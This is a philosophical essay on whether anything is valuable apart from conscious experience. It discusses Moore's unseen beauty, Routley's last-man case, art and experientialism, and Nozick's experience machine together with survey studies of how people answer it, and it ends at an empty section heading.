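Cases of harmful knowledge are weak evidence about whether knowledge is valuable for its own sake. If a biologist discovered how to make a common virus lethal and burned her notes, nearly everyone would think she did the right thing. On Sidgwick's view she destroyed nothing worth having, while on the rival view she destroyed something worth having to protect lives that were worth far more. She was right on both views, so our approval doesn't favour either. The vivisection debate is weak evidence for the same reason. People who cause suffering have to justify it, so they naturally discuss what good it will do. That doesn't show that knowledge obtained without suffering would be worthless.

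Even where praise and pleasure rise together, pleasure may not be the source of the value. People may enjoy beauty and understanding because they recognise that these are good, and Sidgwick would then find the same pattern.

Finally, he challenges his critics to say how they would compare truth with beauty, or either with happiness, if happiness is not the common measure. He reports that he could neither find nor construct a systematic answer that deserved serious consideration. This is a problem for anyone with a long list of ultimate goods, because people have to choose between them. But a common measure would be useful whether or not one exists, so the need for it is weak evidence that happiness is what makes everything else worth having.

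### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley devised a case that removes most instrumental explanations. As Lamb recounts it, the last survivor of the collapse of the world system sets about killing every animal and plant he can, and we can suppose he does it painlessly. Routley was attacking a principle of liberty he found in Western ethics, that people should be able to do what they wish provided they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably. The last man harms no other person, but Routley says he still acts wrongly.

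The usual reasons for protecting a forest, that people will want its timber, medicines and shade, don't apply here. Lamb points out that the man could even put his explosives on a timer so that they go off after his death, in which case he won't miss the forest either.

Lamb argues that if we accept Routley's verdict, the principle of liberty is false. But the case does not require us to say that trees have rights or, without further argument, that they are valuable for their own sake. Lamb quotes the philosopher H. J. McCloskey's remark that even if the last person in the universe had a duty to preserve a great painting, it would not be a duty *to* the painting. Moore asked which of two worlds was better, while Routley asks us to judge a man's action, and we might condemn him for reasons that have little to do with the value of trees.

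The animals are one such reason. A deer that dies painlessly still loses the years it would have enjoyed. Sidgwick counted the happiness of every sentient being, so he could condemn the last man on the deer's behalf. To remove this explanation, suppose that the man is alone with a forest in which nothing can feel. New animals might still evolve there over millions of years, so suppose also that the sun will destroy the planet within a century. The dependence thesis now implies that nothing of value is lost if the forest burns. Some readers will still object to the burning, and others will no longer mind. Routley's original case cannot distinguish these two groups, because both care about the deer.

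We may also be judging the man's character. Anyone who spends his last days destroying whatever he can reach seems spiteful or callous, whatever the results. To check, we can suppose that he leaves the forest alone and lightning burns it down the day after he dies. Anyone who thinks this is a pity is not judging character, but people who condemn the man and feel nothing about the lightning probably were judging his.

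The judgment on his character also needs explaining. Few of us would think him wicked for spending his last days smashing gravel, and the natural explanation is that a forest deserves better treatment than gravel does. A utilitarian can reply that people who enjoy destroying living things are usually dangerous to others, so it is useful for us to detest the trait everywhere, just as Mill thought it useful to love honesty even when a particular honest act does no good. Natural selection might also have favoured such a reaction. This explains quite well why we condemn the man, without giving the forest any value, but it doesn't explain why someone would regret the lightning, where there is nobody to condemn.

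Routley considered keeping the principle of liberty but amending it so that it also forbids wiping out a species or doing anything that would harm other people if they were placed in the environment. This would rule out burning an ordinary forest, since anyone we imagine living there would suffer. Routley called the suggestion "none too adequate". One difficulty is a swamp full of orchids that gives off a gas lethal to humans, where every species also lives elsewhere. The amended principle would let the last man destroy the orchids by draining the swamp, since this would not wipe out a species or harm anyone we imagine living there.

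### The spectator we bring with us

A hedonist has another explanation, which applies to both Moore's worlds and Routley's forest. Sprigge suggests in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?* that when Moore believed he was imagining a beautiful world with nobody in it, he was really imagining that world as it would appear to someone enjoying it. Similarly, readers who picture the last man's forest in ashes may be reacting to how the ashes would look to them.

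Sprigge bases this on a theory of what goodness is. He argues that if anything is good in itself, then fully grasping that it is good must tend to make us want it to exist. He thinks pleasure meets this condition, and finds it absurd to suppose that a species of animal could anticipate pleasure and pain yet seek the pain and avoid the pleasure. He thinks we get our idea of goodness from pleasure and then confusedly apply it to things that are not experiences. When he tries to think like people who find value outside all consciousness, he notices that he imagines the things they value as having an emotional attraction that he thinks only pleasurable experience can have.

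Moore's wording gives the suspicion some support. He fills the ugly world with whatever is "most disgusting to us, for whatever reason". A dung beetle that could compare the two worlds might prefer the ugly one. Moore is describing that world by our reactions to it, even though he asks us to judge it as if nobody were there to react.

But the way we imagine something need not be part of what we imagine. We have to picture an empty room from some viewpoint, perhaps the doorway, but that doesn't mean we are imagining a person standing there. Similarly, Moore could use a pleasant mental image to think about a world that pleases nobody.

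Sprigge's suggestion therefore gives us a reason to distrust the verdict, without showing that Moore was thinking about the wrong thing. We may approve of a pleasant image whatever it depicts. The woman has the same problem, since she presumably pictures the painting with some light on it.

### Can there be value without consciousness?

In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris argues that value unconnected with consciousness is unintelligible. He asks us to imagine a box containing something that could never affect any creature's experience, in this life or any other. He says this would seem, by definition, to be the least interesting thing in the universe.

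The sealed cave is almost such a box, and the woman is interested in what is inside. Harris could reply that the thought of the painting affects her experience. It does, but she would have the same thought if the painting had crumbled last week, and she wants the painting to last. She may be wrong that it deserves her concern, but we can understand her view. Moore claimed in 1903 that unseen beauty has value and had stopped believing it by 1912, and he seems to have understood the claim both times.

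Harris could make his claim true by defining "value" so that only experiences can have it. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley object to a similar definition of morality, on which only human beings count. They say that "moral" and "value" already have meanings, which ordinary usage does not restrict in this way. Such a definition includes a disputed claim about what matters, so anyone who disputes the claim can reject the definition.

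Harris's argument does not count against a more modest view. Morito (2003), in *Intrinsic Value*, describes the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott's position that human consciousness is the source of all value, and that conscious beings can value other things for their own sake. On this view, nothing would have value if nobody had ever valued anything, but what people value need not be an experience. A river could matter because people care about it. The view can explain why the painting matters in the woman's case, since she exists and cares about it, but it will do little to satisfy anyone who thinks the painting would matter even if nobody cared.

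In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended what he called the humanistic principle, which holds that the goodness or badness of anything ultimately comes from its actual or possible contribution to human life and its quality. Macklem and Gardner defend a very similar principle, which they call value-humanism, in *Value, Interest, and Well-Being* (2006). They leave aside whether it should also cover animals.

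Macklem and Gardner deny that the principle commits them to anything as narrow as the dependence thesis, which it resembles. They reject three claims that, they say, utilitarians added to the principle: that things have value only by advancing people's interests, that advancing someone's interests always means increasing their wellbeing, and that wellbeing consists of happiness, understood as good experiences or satisfied desires.

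Much depends on the word "possible" in Raz's principle, or "potential" in Macklem and Gardner's. Macklem and Gardner take it to mean an ability in principle, so a thing qualifies if we can conceive of it contributing to someone's life. The painting in the cave qualifies, since we can conceive of somebody seeing it. Moore's beautiful world probably qualifies too, even though he stipulates that nobody can ever visit it. A thing fails only if no conceivable person could benefit from it, and it is hard to see why we would call something beautiful if nobody could conceivably appreciate it. On this reading, the humanistic principle allows nearly everything that the dependence thesis forbids. It also becomes less clear what the reference to human life adds. If the painting is valuable because it would reward anyone who looked at it, the features that make it rewarding seem to explain its value,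 and the woman already admires those features.

In *Harmful Goods, Harmless Bads* (1993), the philosopher Larry Temkin attacked another general principle, which he called "the Slogan". It holds that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. If the Slogan is true, Moore's filthy world is no worse than the beautiful one, because there is nobody for whom it is worse. People also use the Slogan against egalitarians. If equality is good in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in one respect, which critics call absurd because it would benefit nobody.

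Temkin thinks the Slogan is false, and one of his reasons comes from Derek Parfit's work on future people. Suppose a generation uses up the earth's resources, and this changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. People two centuries later have poor lives that are still worth living, and they would never have existed if their ancestors had been more careful. The result seems worse than what careful ancestors would have left behind, although it is worse for nobody. Temkin also argues that it would be bad for terrible sinners to fare better than saints, even if nobody were worse off as a result.

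Neither example shows that something can be valuable when no conscious being is involved, which is what Moore needs. A hedonist can agree that the careless generation left a worse future because it contains less happiness, without naming anyone who is worse off. The sinners and saints are a more serious challenge to the hedonist, as Ross's two universes were, but they are conscious beings who may or may not fare as they deserve, and an unseen painting is not. If Temkin is right, opponents cannot dismiss unseen beauty by asking whom it benefits, but its defenders still need a reason to think it valuable.

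### Art and the experience of art

People usually make art for an audience, so the dependence thesis might seem more plausible for paintings than for forests. In *A sensible experientialism?*, Grant (2022) examines experientialism, the view that a work's artistic merit depends on how valuable it is, for its own sake, to experience the work with understanding and appreciation. This view was dominant until recently. Grant says he is "allergic" to it but thinks one version can answer all the existing objections.

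Michael Watkins and James Shelley posed one of these objections as a dilemma. Experientialists have to say what makes the experience of a good painting valuable. If it is valuable because it is an experience of that painting, the natural explanation is that the painting is valuable, and the theory is circular. If it is valuable because of how it feels, a drug that produced the same feeling would be as good as the painting, which is absurd.

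Grant thinks experientialists can avoid the problem either way. If a drug makes someone hallucinate van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the drug causes the experience but isn't what the person experiences. Experientialists can say that an experience gives artistic merit only to the thing experienced, so the drug gets none.

They can also avoid the circle, by distinguishing artistic merit from final value. Pleasure and freedom may be good for their own sake, but they aren't good works of art, so these must be different properties. Grant's version then runs in this order:

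1. A work's beauty, imagination or perceptiveness gives it final value.
2. Because the work has final value, appreciating it has final value.
3. Because appreciating it has final value, the work has artistic merit.

Nothing in this list explains itself, so the explanation is no longer circular. But the first step gives the work a value that does not come from anyone's experience of it. Someone could accept Grant's experientialism and still agree with the woman that the painting is worth preserving for its own sake. The painting might even keep its artistic merit in the sealed cave, if that merit depends on the experience the painting would give someone who saw it.

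A supporter of the dependence thesis needs the other version, on which the experience of art is valuable because of how it feels. Picasso's *Guernica* is an awkward case for this version. Looking at it is disturbing and disorienting, and Shelley argues that these qualities do not explain why the experience is worth having. He says the explanation has to mention features of the painting, such as its moral eloquence and its vision of human suffering. A hedonist can correctly answer that people often find it satisfying to be moved. But a sentimental picture of a puppy may satisfy more people more reliably, and few critics would call it the better painting. The hedonist could add that some satisfactions count for more than others, but would then have to explain why.

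Macklem and Gardner raise the same question with James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. Joyce could have written a sequel to *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, which many more readers would have enjoyed. Instead he wrote a famously obscure book that has mostly interested scholars. If a book's value lies only in the interests it serves, it is hard to see how his choice was justified.

Macklem and Gardner consider several defences of Joyce. He might reasonably have expected *Finnegans Wake* to be the future of the novel, but a sequel to a proven success was an even safer bet. Experimental books help to keep literary culture lively, but popular ones help to keep the population reading. Perhaps writers do better overall by following their instincts, and Joyce was right to do so. Macklem and Gardner accept that this could justify Joyce, but on this defence the book itself has little value, and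 the people who devote years to studying it are mistaken about what they are studying.

The remaining defence is that highbrow interests carry more weight. Macklem and Gardner ask why they should. If the answer is that they lead to the satisfaction of more interests later, this repeats the argument about literary culture. If the answer is that *Finnegans Wake* is the more intriguing or inventive book, then its quality explains why an interest in it matters, and serving interests is not the only value. This conclusion holds if Joyce was justified in writing it and the book's value is central to the reason why. A reader who thinks Joyce should have written the sequel instead can reject the conclusion.

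## The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you felt you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you actually lay wired up in a tank. Unlike Moore's beautiful world and the last man's forest, which contain nobody whose life could go well or badly, this example is about your own life.

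Nozick described the machine again in 1989, in a version quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. You would plug in for the rest of your life and forget doing so. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and everyone else may have one too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and help. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and for decades philosophers treated the refusal as a refutation of hedonism. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014) lists more than two dozen who did.

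### From refusing to a claim about value

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine would give me better experiences than any real life open to me.
2. I would still not plug in.
3. So I care about something besides my own experiences.
4. So something besides experience is good for me.

If the conclusion is true, hedonism is false, and so is every other theory on which wellbeing consists only of mental states. *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins, 2016) explains that this made the argument famous, because older critics had said that hedonists value the wrong mental states. Freud, for example, refused painkillers in his last illness because they dulled his thinking, which suggests that clear thought can be worth more than comfort. But clear thought is also a mental state, so the machine could supply it.

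Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 if people refuse the machine because they are squeamish about electrodes or doubt that it would work. The move from step 3 to step 4 has the gap Heathwood found in Mill's proof, since it also assumes that whatever a person desires for its own sake is good for that person. Anyone who rejects Mill's proof for that reason can't accept this argument as it stands.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Nearly everyone cares about living in the real world, and the best explanation may be that living in it is good for us. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls 2018) separates two claims this version relies on. The first is that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. The second is that they prefer it because reality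 matters to them for its own sake. Surveys can test the first claim directly and provide some evidence about the second.

Hawkins illustrates the gap before step 4 with her own case. She would refuse to enter the machine because she would never learn what became of the people she loves. She is fairly sure that she would want to know this even if knowing were bad for her, so her refusal doesn't show that knowledge is good for her. We can't fix this by counting only the refusals that people make out of self-interest, because to identify those we would need to know what is in a person's interest, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

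This helps hedonism as a theory of wellbeing, but it does much less to support the dependence thesis, which covers everything worth valuing for its own sake, not only what is good for the person who values it. Hawkins wants to know how her family's lives turn out, and a convincing simulation would not tell her. If her wish is reasonable for some reason other than its effect on anyone's experience, the dependence thesis is false, whether or not knowing would be good for her. A defender of the thesis therefore still has to explain the wish.

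Many readers also take Nozick to mean that nobody should ever plug in. Hawkins's students object that the machine might be a good option for a homeless orphan in a slum, and she thinks their point is reasonable, but it doesn't support hedonism. Nozick said in 1989 that his question was whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tie for best. Someone can answer no and still think it would be better than a miserable real life.

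### What people choose when asked

A person may have several motives for refusing at once. Let G be the extra enjoyment that the machine offers over the real life available, let R be the weight the person gives to living in the real world for its own sake, and let S be the pull of leaving things as they are. If these simply add up, which is surely too neat, someone now living in the real world turns the machine down when

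R + S > G

Nozick's argument depends on people valuing contact with reality for its own sake. But a refusal to enter the machine shows only that this value, combined with any irrational preference for keeping things as they are, outweighs the gain in experienced wellbeing. That preference, which psychologists call status quo bias, might explain the refusal by itself.

When Weijers put Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, 66 refused to plug in. He asked them why. By his count, about a third of the refusers rejected some part of the story, such as by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% disliked having to come out every two years to choose new experiences, as Nozick's 1974 version requires. He classed a further 10% as overreacting, including people who called the machine unnatural. That seems unfair, since Nozick himself gave the machine's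 artificiality as a reason to stay out.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice so that staying in the machine was the status quo. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine being told that they had been connected to a machine by mistake and had been living in it all along. They could return to real life, or stay and have the memory of being told erased. Of the 24 who read that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13% chose to leave. In a second group, who read that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% chose to leave. A third group learned nothing about their real lives, and 54% chose to leave. Summaries often give only the 13% from the prison version.

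With the status quo reversed, a person leaves the machine when

R > G + S

In the prison version G is very large, so nearly anyone would stay, including people who care a lot about reality. The Monaco version is more informative because the real life there is presumably the more enjoyable one. Hedonists and people who value reality should therefore both want to leave, yet half of the students stayed. Something other than enjoyment or contact with reality must have led them to stay.

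De Brigard concludes that status quo bias also explains why people refuse Nozick's offer, so their refusal isn't evidence that they value being in touch with reality. His results support a strong S but don't show that R is zero, because a bias strong enough to explain the refusals need not be the whole explanation. The groups were also small, and as Weijers notes, De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original scenario, so we can't tell how much the reversal changed their answers. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) defends the same position with the same reversed scenario, adds risk aversion as a possible influence, and points to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life.

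Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. His students read about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and the students had to say which would be best for him, ignoring his family and society. Of about 80 students, 54.5% chose the machine for Boris, while only 16% of those who read Nozick's version chose it for themselves.

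An earlier run of the survey suggests that removing status quo bias does not explain the whole rise. In 2011 Weijers compared a story in which the stranger already divided his time between the machine and reality with one in which he did not. In the divided version 75 of 124 students chose the machine, against 45 of 93 in the other. The difference of about 12 percentage points just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Much of the larger rise probably came from asking about a stranger and describing the machine more attractively.

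Weijers concludes only that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that reduce wellbeing to mental states. That seems right, since the students who chose the machine for Boris may have thought reality worth something and the extra enjoyment worth more. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism and argues that it also fits De Brigard's figures, because many more people stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. But 45% of Weijers's students chose reality for Boris even though it would be less enjoyable. If they followed the instructions, R was greater than G for them, and status quo bias can explain little of their choice.

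### Real people and better copies

People who stay where they are also keep the people they know, both in Nozick's story, where the reader's family is outside the machine, and in De Brigard's, where leaving means starting again among strangers. The apparent bias towards the status quo may therefore be partly attachment to those people.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested this on American adults recruited online. In one version, the machine served a single user, who would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42% of 140 respondents said it would be best for them to accept. In the other, their family and friends had all already entered machines of their own, and 68% of 101 respondents accepted.

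Weijers takes the difference to mean that people don't value reality very much without their families in it. That may be right, but the objection to hedonism still stands. Even in the first version, the machine offered more enjoyable company than real life did. A woman who refuses it because her actual sister is outside cares about something other than how the company feels. The survey suggests that many people value particular other people, and that reality matters to them largely because those people are in it.

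A hedonist can reasonably reply that respondents may have refused because they pictured their families grieving, and grief is an experience. The instructions told them to ignore effects on their families, but people don't always manage to do that. In the second version, the families were already in machines, so respondents had neither guilt about leaving them to grieve nor their company to stay for. To separate these two motives, a survey could say that respondents' families will forget them completely and be no less happy.

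Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of their participants would accept a short version of the machine, while 53% would accept the pill. Part of the difference may arise because a pill is more familiar than a machine. But the pill also leaves people in the real world and changes only how they feel about it, so the result is consistent both with people disliking machines and with their valuing contact with reality. Nearly half refused even the pill. Some of them may want their feelings to fit what is happening in their lives, which would be another value beyond feeling good.

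Guido Löhr gave several versions of the experience machine thought experiment to philosophers and laypeople, and found that the philosophers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, he judged that 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had failed to imagine the case as described. One philosopher, for example, explained that his girlfriend would be sad. Löhr admits that his way of sorting the explanations is somewhat crude, but his results make it hard to dismiss the other surveys on the ground that their participants were untrained.

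Kelly Inglis asked participants to judge a future for the whole world rather than make a personal choice. In that future, every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high, like heroin, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of her participants, at a Chinese university, called this a good future that we should try to bring about. The result counts against the view that how good the world is depends only on how much pleasure it contains. It counts less against the view that good experience has to be varied and interesting. The participants' answers may also reflect their own boredom or disgust at the idea, which people connected to the machine would not feel.

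All these surveys measure what people would choose or recommend, and people could be wrong about what is valuable even if they all refused the machine or all accepted it. The percentages matter because Nozick's followers claimed that nearly everyone refuses, and that the value of reality best explains why. The surveys have made both claims much less secure. To support hedonism, though, a survey would have to show that people don't care which of two lives is real when both feel equally good, and neither De Brigard nor Weijers offered anyone that comparison.

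### Two lives that feel the same

In 2016 the philosopher Eden Lin proposed using the machine this way, by comparing two lives that are identical in experience but differ in their relation to reality. Roger Crisp had made a similar comparison earlier, and Hawkins presents it as a story about twins. Molly has a wonderful life in the real world and dies at 100. Neuropsychologists take Polly away at birth and connect her to a machine, where every moment of her life feels exactly like the same moment of Molly's. Polly also dies content at 100.

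The argument is now shorter:

1. If hedonism is true, two lives that feel exactly the same are equally good for the people who live them.
2. Molly's life was better for her than Polly's was for Polly.
3. So hedonism is false.

The argument does not require anyone to say whether they would plug in, or whether anyone should. Both lives are over and the machine offers no extra enjoyment, so fear of malfunction and attachment to the status quo have little influence on the comparison. Even a reader who would plug in for more pleasure can accept the argument. Nor does it infer what is good for people from what they want, because the second premise is already about what is good. The argument therefore depends on that premise, and anyone who accepts it must give up the experience requirement.

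Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that morality distorts our judgment here. Molly presumably helped people and Polly helped nobody, so we may admire Molly's life more and mistake this for thinking that it was better for her. We can meet this objection by changing the story so that Molly lived alone on an island, studied the tides, taught herself mathematics and helped nobody. If her life still seems better for her than Polly's was for Polly, her good works are not the reason. Some readers will find that the difference has shrunk without the friends and the good deeds, which suggests that de Lazari-Radek and Singer were partly right.

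Cosker-Rowland surveyed 81 people about a version of Boris's choice in which both lives are equally long and happy, and 73 said that Boris should choose the real life. The explanations from the other eight showed that seven had either ticked the wrong box or assumed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a severe flaw. Cosker-Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two answers. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. These explanations are better evidence than the 90% figure. But people tend to look for reasons that support an answer they have just given, and the survey could easily have included a third option.

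The other difficulty is the freebie problem. Suppose you are 99% sure that hedonism is true and think there is a 1% chance that contact with reality adds some amount v to the value of a life. Choosing the real life then brings an expected gain of 0.01 × v and no expected loss, so even a nearly convinced hedonist should tell Boris to choose it. This is a strong objection to survey questions about what Boris should do. It is weaker against Lin, who asks which life is better, because someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should choose the real life but still say that the two are probably equal. The freebie problem therefore doesn't explain why a reader would feel confident that Molly's life was better.

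Lin's version leaves open what Polly was missing. Hawkins points out that it might be knowledge, since most of what Polly believed about her life was false. It might instead be getting what she wanted, since she wished to visit Japan and never went, although she had fond memories of a trip there.

### Where the attachment to reality comes from

Matthew Silverstein's defence of hedonism, a 2000 reply to Nozick, contains the strongest form of the instrumental diagnosis. On his account, people became attached to reality because keeping track of it usually makes them happy, while deception often ends in suffering. A woman who wrongly trusts her business partner, for example, loses her savings. After enough experiences of this kind, people want the truth without asking what it will do for them. The machine is a rare case in which deception doesn't make people less happy, but they still have the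 desire for truth that they formed in ordinary life.

If Silverstein is right, people would refuse the machine even if hedonism were true, so their refusal gives us no reason to think hedonism is false. The same goes for the feeling that Molly's life was better than Polly's. People who care about the truth generally live happier lives, so a hedonist can even approve of the desire for reality, as Railton's sophisticated hedonist approves of loyalty.

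The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein relies on psychological hedonism, the view that pleasure is all that ultimately motivates us. People who turn down the more pleasant life look like counterexamples, and it is just speculation to say that they unconsciously desire pleasure. This would be a good reply to someone who thought that these people were really seeking pleasure. But Silverstein can agree that they want reality itself, just as Allport's rich banker wants the sea though he no longer needs a sailor's wages. Silverstein needs to claim only that pleasure and pain originally gave them that desire. He seems to believe the broader claim that pleasure shapes all our desires, but his reply to Nozick doesn't depend on it.

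The claim about origins is plausible, though hard to check. It seems to imply that people who have mostly been hurt by the truth will be more willing to plug in. In Weijers's 2018 survey, respondents who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept the machine. But depressed people also have more enjoyment to gain from it, and Weijers warns that he did not correct for the large number of traits he examined. A better test would be to find people who grew up among kind and skilful liars and ask whether they minded being deceived.

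If the story is true, it weakens the evidence against hedonism, because the boy would learn to hate false beliefs about ice whether or not truth had any value of its own. But it does not support hedonism. To conclude that only happiness justifies the desire for reality, we would also have to assume that a desire is worth satisfying only for the sake of whatever gave rise to it. That is hard to believe. Allport's musician began to practise seriously because a rebuke stung him, but nobody would infer that the point of his playing is to avoid rebukes.

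The same reasoning applies to the desire for happiness. Animals that enjoyed eating and hated injury would have tended to survive and reproduce whether or not enjoyment was good in itself, so we would probably want pleasure in either case. If a desire is no evidence of value when we would have it whether or not its object was good, then our desire for pleasure is no evidence that pleasure is good.

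Hedonists usually answer that they don't rely on the desire. They say we can tell pleasure is good by attending to how it feels, but can't examine contact with reality in this way, since Polly's life felt just like Molly's. This difference gives hedonists some reason to be more confident that pleasure is good than that contact with reality is. It doesn't show that pleasure is the only good, because we can't learn whether other things are good by attending to how pleasure feels.

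### A pill for the joy of discovery

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky describes a more limited version of the experience machine. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and Yudkowsky told him that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that the pills would be far more fun than the real thing. Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take one, and each was surprised by the other.

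In one argument, Yudkowsky considers taking ibuprofen for a headache while writing. He wants the pain to stop for its own sake, and he also wants to finish the post. The pill brings relief, but relief needn't be his only reason for taking it, or even his main one. Similarly, discoveries make scientists happy, but it doesn't follow that happiness is the only reason to make them. To reduce all value to happiness, someone would have to show that happiness is the only result that ever counts, which is much harder than showing that it is nearly always one of the results.

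This point about motives is fair, but Railton's sophisticated hedonist could accept it. The pill matters more to the argument because it provides the joy without the discovery. If discovery matters only for the joy it brings, the pill leaves out nothing that matters.

Yudkowsky does not go as far as the woman who hopes the cave painting will last. He decides that he would not value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them, and he can't think of any lifeless object he values as an end. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if somebody really discovers something and somebody enjoys it.

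Moore's later view left room for the position that everything valuable involves somebody's experience, but that how the experience feels is not all that counts. Yudkowsky would prefer a future where people achieved happiness by their own efforts to one where a hidden puppet master arranged it, even if the people felt the same in both. The formula combining welfarism with the experience requirement cannot allow for this preference.

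A hedonist might say that Yudkowsky has only described his own preference. He dislikes the pill and Stock likes it, and neither reaction shows whether a discovery is worth more than a perfect imitation of one.

### Choosing what to live for

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on the foundations of morality, accepts that people differ in this way and thinks it counts against hedonism. He is a moral anti-realist, meaning he doesn't believe that any facts about what is worth pursuing hold for everyone, whatever they care about. In his view, neither person makes a mistake if one adopts pleasure as a life goal and the other adopts a goal that isn't about experience, such as raising a loving family or working out how the universe began.

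Gloor thinks that hedonists move between two claims when they say that pleasure is good. The first, which almost everybody accepts, is that pleasure is always unobjectionable in itself and that we often come to want it. The second is that we should always want more pleasure, and that no state of mind without it is worth wanting for its own sake. He denies that anyone can learn the second claim by attending to a pleasant feeling, because it is about how to treat pleasure in every part of life. He says he would not work hard to secure millions of years of happiness if only his own life were at stake, and he doubts that his pleasures feel any different from a hedonist's.

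In one of his thought experiments, a disaster separated a couple eleven years ago. They promised to look for each other, and did so for a decade, until each concluded that the other must be dead. They are now queuing a few kilometres apart for two experience machines, and only you know it. If you say nothing, each will soon enjoy a perfect reunion with a simulation of the other. If you tell them, they will have to wait a little longer for the real reunion. A hedonist thinking only of how the couple will feel should let them go in. Many people would find it very hard to keep quiet, and their reluctance can't come from a wish to protect their own relationships or their own place in the real world, though it might still come from the kind of attachment that Silverstein describes.

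One reader replied to Gloor by imagining the opposite machine, which gives its users nothing but simulated torture. This seems about as bad as anything could be, and learning that the torturers aren't real hardly makes it seem better. The reader argued that if experience is all that matters when lives go badly, we should expect it to be central when they go well. Gloor answers that happiness and suffering may differ in this respect. The example shows that experience can matter enormously without any contact with reality, but not that reality never matters. If two people suffer equally because they believe their children have died, and only one of them is right, many of us would think that something worse has happened to that one.

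Gloor's objection to the argument from introspection does not depend on his anti-realism. Even someone who believes in facts about value can agree that we can learn little about anything else from a pleasant feeling. But his claim that nobody is mistaken, whether they would gladly plug in or refuse, does depend on it. If there are no facts about what is worth pursuing, hedonists can't say that the couple should care only about how the reunion feels, and Nozick can't say that a life in the machine would be missing something good.

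Anti-realism also doesn't protect every goal equally from criticism. Gloor can still call the guru's follower mistaken, because the man would reject his own devotion if he knew the facts. Someone who still refuses the machine after hearing Silverstein's account of where the refusal came from has passed at least that test.

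## The businessman who never learns he was deceived

A person can be badly wrong about his own life even outside an experience machine. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loves him, his colleagues respect him and he has achieved a great deal. In fact his family and colleagues were only pretending, and his achievements were not what he thought they were, but he never suspected any of this.

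Hawkins mentions similar stories. L. W. Sumner wrote about someone who is happy with a secretly unfaithful partner, and T. M. Scanlon about a man whose supposed friends despise him. Unlike Polly, these people live in real houses and eat real dinners, so the missing love or respect is presumably what troubles us about their lives.

We can compare the businessman with a luckier man who had the same experiences from birth to death but whose family really did love him. A loving family would probably have enjoyed his company more than a family of actors, so we also have to suppose that the actors made up the difference by enjoying other things. If the deceived man was still worse off than the lucky one, the experience requirement is false. If he was no worse off but something was still bad about his life, that counts against welfarism. Anyone who accepts both doctrines has to say that the deception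 wasn't bad in itself.

### Being well off and having a good life

Kagan suggested in 1994 that how well off a person is may be one thing and how well his life is going another. Sušnik (2020), in *Death as a fact of life*, sets out his reasons and builds on them. Applied to the businessman, the argument runs:

1. A person consists of a body and a mind.
2. Something can benefit or harm a person only if it makes a difference to his body or mind.
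3. The pretence left the businessman's body and mind just as real love would have left them.
4. So he was no worse off for being without real love.

A life, by contrast, is something like a sequence of events or facts. One fact about this man's life is that his wife did not love him, so his life may have gone badly even though he was well off. Sušnik applies the same distinction to a version of the Sisyphus myth in which the gods make Sisyphus crave rolling his stone. He enjoys himself enormously and is doing well, but his life is pointless.

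The argument depends heavily on step 2. Kagan found a very similar premise overwhelmingly plausible but admitted that he had no argument for it, and people who think that undiscovered betrayal harms its victim have no obvious reason to accept it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that some harms, such as betrayal, lie in a person's relations to other people and things. Step 2 is also weaker than the experience requirement, because it allows for changes to the body as well as the mind. Sušnik accepts that a fatal disease without symptoms harms a person who never notices it, since it changes her body.

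We can test Kagan's distinction by imagining that the businessman's mother, who loves him, learns of the deception. She would be upset for him, and it would be odd to tell her that only the sequence of events deserved her pity. Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what someone who rationally cared about him would want for him. By that definition, the mother's reaction suggests that the deception was bad for the man himself. A hedonist could reply that she is upset because she can't help imagining him finding out. That may be part of the reason, but she would probably still be sad after his funeral, when he can no longer find out.

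Even if Kagan is right, his distinction gives the dependence thesis little support. It preserves the experience requirement by counting the deception as bad for the man's life but not for his wellbeing. If it matters that a life goes badly in this way, the love of one's family is worth wanting for more than how it feels. A defender of the dependence thesis would have to add that a life going badly in this way doesn't matter.

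### The stranger who recovers

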